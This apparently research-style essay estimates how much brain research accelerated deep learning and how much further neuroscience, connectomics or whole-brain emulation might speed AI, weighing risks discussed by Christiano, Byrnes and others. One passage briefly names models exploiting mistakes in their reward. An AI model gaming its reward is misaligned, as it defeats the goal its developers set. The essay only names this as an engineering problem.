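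The example of the brain probably mattered more to deep learning than birds did to powered flight. Without birds, powered flight would probably have been delayed only briefly, because people would still have learned from kites that a surface can lift a weight, and they would still have needed light engines. Aircraft designers could also test a wing in a wind tunnel before building the whole machine, whereas in 1990 no theory or small experiment could show that very large networks would work.

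### How long a delay?

People discovered the backward method of computing gradients about ten times between 1960 and 1987, and about six of those discoveries had nothing to do with neural networks. If discoveries come at random but at a steady rate, the average wait for one is 2.7 years counting all ten, and 4.5 years counting only the six. Without the people who were thinking about neurons, the method would then have arrived less than two years later on average.

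Path dependence, the way early choices shape later ones, suggests a much longer delay. Once a method is ahead, it attracts students, software and money, which help it stay ahead. Without researchers who believed in neural networks, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest would probably have used support vector machines and hand-designed features, and companies would have invested in improving those methods.

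Computing power and data limit how much not having the brain as a model could have delayed deep learning. Video games paid for the graphics chips that deep networks needed and the internet supplied the images, and both would have arrived without neural networks. At the MIT panel, Hassabis compared the internet's role in AI to that of coal and oil in the Industrial Revolution. Any delay would therefore have started in about 2010. Somebody would first have had to want to try deep networks, despite the standard warnings about local solutions and too many parameters, which could have taken anywhere from no time to ten years. Working out convolution, good starting weights and suitable units on a fast computer might then have taken five years.

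This gives a delay of roughly 5 to 15 years, which would put the breakthrough of 2012 somewhere between 2017 and 2027. Different assumptions change the estimate:

| Assumption | Likely delay |
| --- | --- |
| Engineers still have the general picture of neurons and synapses, but no later physiology | 0 to 5 years |
| Nobody has that picture | 5 to 15 years |
| Nobody has that picture, and rival methods improve enough to keep most of the money and talent | 20 years or more |

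The estimate also assumes that psychologists would not have come up with the idea of a network that learns on their own. They might have, since philosophers and psychologists explained learning as the strengthening of associations long before anyone could measure a synapse, and a network of associations is similar to a network of neurons. In that case, the delay would be near the bottom of the range.

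## How much AI progress would further brain research produce?

The example of the brain probably brought deep learning forward by some years, but people who fund or carry out brain research today can't infer from this what more of it would do. The question matters a lot to people who hope for whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which need only reproduce the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

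Some people expect a brain emulation to be safer than other advanced AI because it would start out with a human's values. In May 2023 about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether emulation could arrive soon enough to help. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) mentions a worry that the neuroscience needed for emulation would advance other AI without making it safer, and says there was no consensus on this.

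80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that emulations may turn out less intelligent than other AI. People might then build the other AI anyway, and the world would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. The piece also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a particular one, is less safe than other kinds. If Bostrom is right, partial progress toward emulation could do more harm than none, because it could lead to neuromorphic AI.

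Others want brain research to speed up AI. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that investors including Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm have put $500 million into Flourish, which is reverse-engineering real neurons. The company promises AI that needs only as much power as a laptop, instead of a server rack. If Flourish fails, lack of money will be a less convincing explanation than it was for most earlier brain-inspired systems.

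### Extrapolating from the record

Over about 80 years, engineers took perhaps five specific mechanisms from research on nerve cells and circuits, or about one every 16 years. These were the threshold unit, layers of feature detectors with pooling, lateral inhibition, the rectified unit, and the protection of important synapses from change. Today's leading language models still use the threshold unit's weighted sums and descendants of the rectified unit, but not the other three mechanisms.

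The borrowing was also slow. Fukushima published the neocognitron 18 years after Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, and a convolutional network first won the ImageNet contest 32 years after that. If new findings took half as long, this year's brain research would start to affect leading AI systems in the early 2050s.

Machine learning did not borrow more from neuroscience as neuroscience grew. Neuroscientists published hundreds of thousands of papers between 1970 and 2019, but the clearest borrowing from them is elastic weight consolidation, which few people use in large models. If this pattern continues, brain research will contribute very little to AI progress in the next decade.

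Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, made a similar argument in an online forum in 2022. He was replying to Cameron Berg, who had studied cognitive science. Berg had posted a summary of Zador and colleagues' NeuroAI paper and urged people working on AI safety to take brain-based AI much more seriously. Christiano wrote that scaling up simple systems was working better than almost all sceptics had expected, and that the relative importance of existing insights from neuroscience had been "consistently decaying".

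Berg pointed out that LeCun, Bengio, Sejnowski and Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind had co-written the paper, and that some of them could steer research at leading laboratories. Christiano answered that 27 people holding a view doesn't show that the view is spreading, and that the paper seemed to be an attempt to revive one that had lost favour. He cited a survey of language researchers in which about 17% thought scaling would solve practically any problem, and guessed that the figure had been under 5% before 2018. But 60% of those surveyed still expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the five best results of 2030. Berg warned against extrapolating such figures, since a straight line from 5% in 2018 through 17% in 2022 would reach 56% by 2035.

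Christiano's view of the trend has been more accurate so far, since the leading laboratories have not turned to brain-based designs. But his claim was about existing insights. When another participant suggested that brain scanning might improve enormously, Christiano agreed that much more detailed measurements could produce different and more useful insights.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

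Those measurements are improving quickly. Hubel and Wiesel studied 303 cells one at a time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can now record from several thousand neurons at once with electrodes, and from about a million in a mouse's cortex with optical methods. Accounting for recording speed as well as the number of neurons, they estimate that recordings carry about 100 times as much data as in 2008. Tracing one neuron's connections cost an estimated $16,500 in the first complete wiring diagram, that of the worm *C. elegans*, but only about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to spend five years collecting data for a model of the human brain, but reports remaining doubts about whether the model is feasible or would be useful.

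A wiring diagram may be of little use by itself. Researchers have had the worm's complete diagram for nearly four decades, yet *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, says that the most advanced simulation of the worm reproduces basic movements but can't learn. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues kept a car in its lane with a controller of 19 units whose wiring was loosely based on the worm's, but the leading AI systems don't use this design. Gershman's argument that data need a theory applies here too, and Zanichelli and colleagues themselves call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

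Growth in computing power is a better reason to expect more spillover. It took about 25 years for computers and datasets to become large enough for backpropagation to work well. Other ideas from neuroscience may have failed for the same reason, and researchers can now test them again at low cost.

AI could also make neuroscience easier to apply to machine learning. In the past, ideas moved between the fields when somebody happened to know both. A language model can read thousands of physiology papers, turn a reported circuit into a program and try it on a small network. But much of what it found would probably come from papers already in print, so this is only a weak reason to expect more from new brain research. The same model can also search mathematics and statistics for ideas, or try variations on existing designs, so neuroscience could contribute more ideas than before and still account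 for a smaller share of progress.

Brain recordings might be useful to engineers who don't understand them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists training AI systems on brain data as one of seven ways neuroscience could make AI safer. A network trained to predict brain activity might learn something that nobody has put into words, which would avoid Gershman's objection. There is almost no historical evidence about this possibility, because nobody had enough recordings to try it. But the recordings would have to compete with text and video, which are far cheaper to collect.

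There are also reasons to expect brain research to contribute less to AI than it did in the past. In 1980 engineers had no good way to recognize a shape wherever it appeared in an image, so even a rough idea from the visual cortex was an improvement. A new idea now has to beat designs that thousands of engineers have refined, on chips built for those designs. Engineers also work on problems that physiologists have had little reason to study, such as reducing the memory that a long text takes up or stopping a model from exploiting mistakes in its reward. Many neuroscientists look in the brain for algorithms that engineers already have, such as distributional reinforcement learning, and this work can explain the brain well without giving engineers anything new.

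### A rough estimate

A simple calculation shows how much depends on neuroscience's current share of progress. Let s be the share of each year's algorithmic progress that would not happen without current brain research. If the effect is proportional to the amount of research, doubling the research adds

s × 365 days

of progress a year, where a day of progress is what better algorithms now achieve in an average day.

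| Share of progress (s) | Extra progress per year if brain research doubles |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9 hours |
| 1% | 4 days |
| 10% | 37 days |

At 1%, ten years of doubled research would put AI about five weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

Further brain research seems likely to produce less than 1% of AI progress, and the true figure may be closer to 0.1%. A share of 10% looks much too high. Gundlach and colleagues could explain gains totaling a factor of 3,360, and everything except the transformer and the better balance of size and data contributed a factor of about 2.6, or 12% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of those smaller changes did not come from neuroscience, and the few with a link to the brain go back to old findings, which new research can't affect.

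Emulation research is also a small part of brain research. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly towards emulation, or probably no more than 5,000 including related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. If the whole 1% came from those 5,000 people, adding another 500 would increase their number by a tenth and speed up AI by about nine hours a year.

These figures are probably too high because they assume proportionality, whereas researchers tend to pursue the most promising projects first. The extra days would also mostly arrive decades later because of the delay between a finding and its use.

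### One large insight

The calculation breaks down if progress comes from rare, large discoveries. Suppose that brain research has a 1% chance each year of producing an insight that moves AI forward by five years. If doubling the research doubles that chance, it adds on average

0.01 × 5 × 365 ≈ 18 days

of progress a year, over four times as much as a steady share of 1%. Almost every year it would add nothing.

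Brain research may occasionally produce a finding that moves AI forward by five years, although it is hard to name one since 1962. If the chance of such a finding were 1% a year, 60 years without one would be more likely than not (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Even at 5% a year, a 60-year gap would happen about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), and doubling the research would then add about 91 days of AI progress a year on average. The record is therefore good evidence about the usual effect of brain research but weak evidence about the average effect, which could come mostly from rare findings.

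The size of the insight is just as uncertain. *Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that a new kind of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. If that work started from a finding about the brain, measuring the finding's contribution in days of progress would be meaningless. Byrnes admits that his view is unusual and that language models developed very differently. His figure is hard to believe because backpropagation and the transformer both needed an enormous amount of engineering after the original idea, though two examples can't rule it out.

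An insight from neuroscience also saves only the time it would have taken someone to find it another way. If AI research became five times as fast, an insight that would have saved five years would save one. The growing use of AI in AI research therefore reduces how much even a very good idea from neuroscience could add.

### Wiring maps and learning rules

The estimates so far treat all brain research alike, but some kinds are probably much more useful to AI than others. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that mapping the brain's wiring would help AI developers only slightly. He thinks the cortex runs a learning algorithm, and its connections are mostly what the algorithm has learned. A map of them is like the weights of a trained network, which reveal little about how the network was trained. He expects maps to help much more with the hypothalamus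 and brainstem, where hundreds of specialized circuits produce innate drives. Developers don't need those circuits to make AI more capable, but they might learn from them how to make AI care about people.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, is more pessimistic. It argues that nobody can emulate a whole brain without first emulating parts of it, and that AI companies would use those parts long before the whole was ready. Solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would therefore do harm. On this view, the fact that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far is not reassuring, because neuroscientists have not yet understood enough of the brain to offer much. But the essay objects only to research that aims at emulation, and predicts that ordinary neuroscience will produce little that is dangerous any time soon.

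In the comments on the essay, Byrnes agreed with it about projects aiming at complete human emulation but defended wiring maps. He doubted that AI developers could gain much by copying a piece of brain they didn't understand. He noted that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor. The essay's author replied that the argument was not mainly about wiring maps and admitted being unsure whether such maps would advance AI.

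Byrnes has the better argument on wiring maps, and the likely cost of emulation supports it. According to the 2026 memo, a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 data-centre chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A company would gain much more from a compact learning rule than from an expensive copy of a brain. This suggests that research into how synapses change, such as the recent experiments on teaching signals in mice, is more likely to advance AI than maps are. Emulation needs this research too, because an emulation that didn't model these changes could not form new memories.

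The two surveys by people in the field cover these risks in less detail. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI built like a brain would be easier to align with human values, but their report is technical and leaves out ethical and social questions. Mineault and colleagues discuss the benefits more fully. They want AI to share people's ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate. They also note that people wage war and have biases, and therefore recommend copying selected properties instead of whole minds. They warn that some approaches could increase risk, and they prefer methods that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". This preference may be hard to apply, because an AI system that copes better with unfamiliar situations is also more capable.

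Timing probably matters more than any of these distinctions. The memo reports that experts expect human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and its author expects AI to match people well before then. If the most useful partial results come shortly before a full emulation, they will arrive too late to speed up AI much. This could change if governments halted other AI development. According to the memo, most of emulation's value lies in that scenario, since a halt would give the technology time to mature. But spillover from emulation research to AI would also be most dangerous then, because a compact learning rule taken from the brain might let someone get round the halt by building advanced AI with little computing power.
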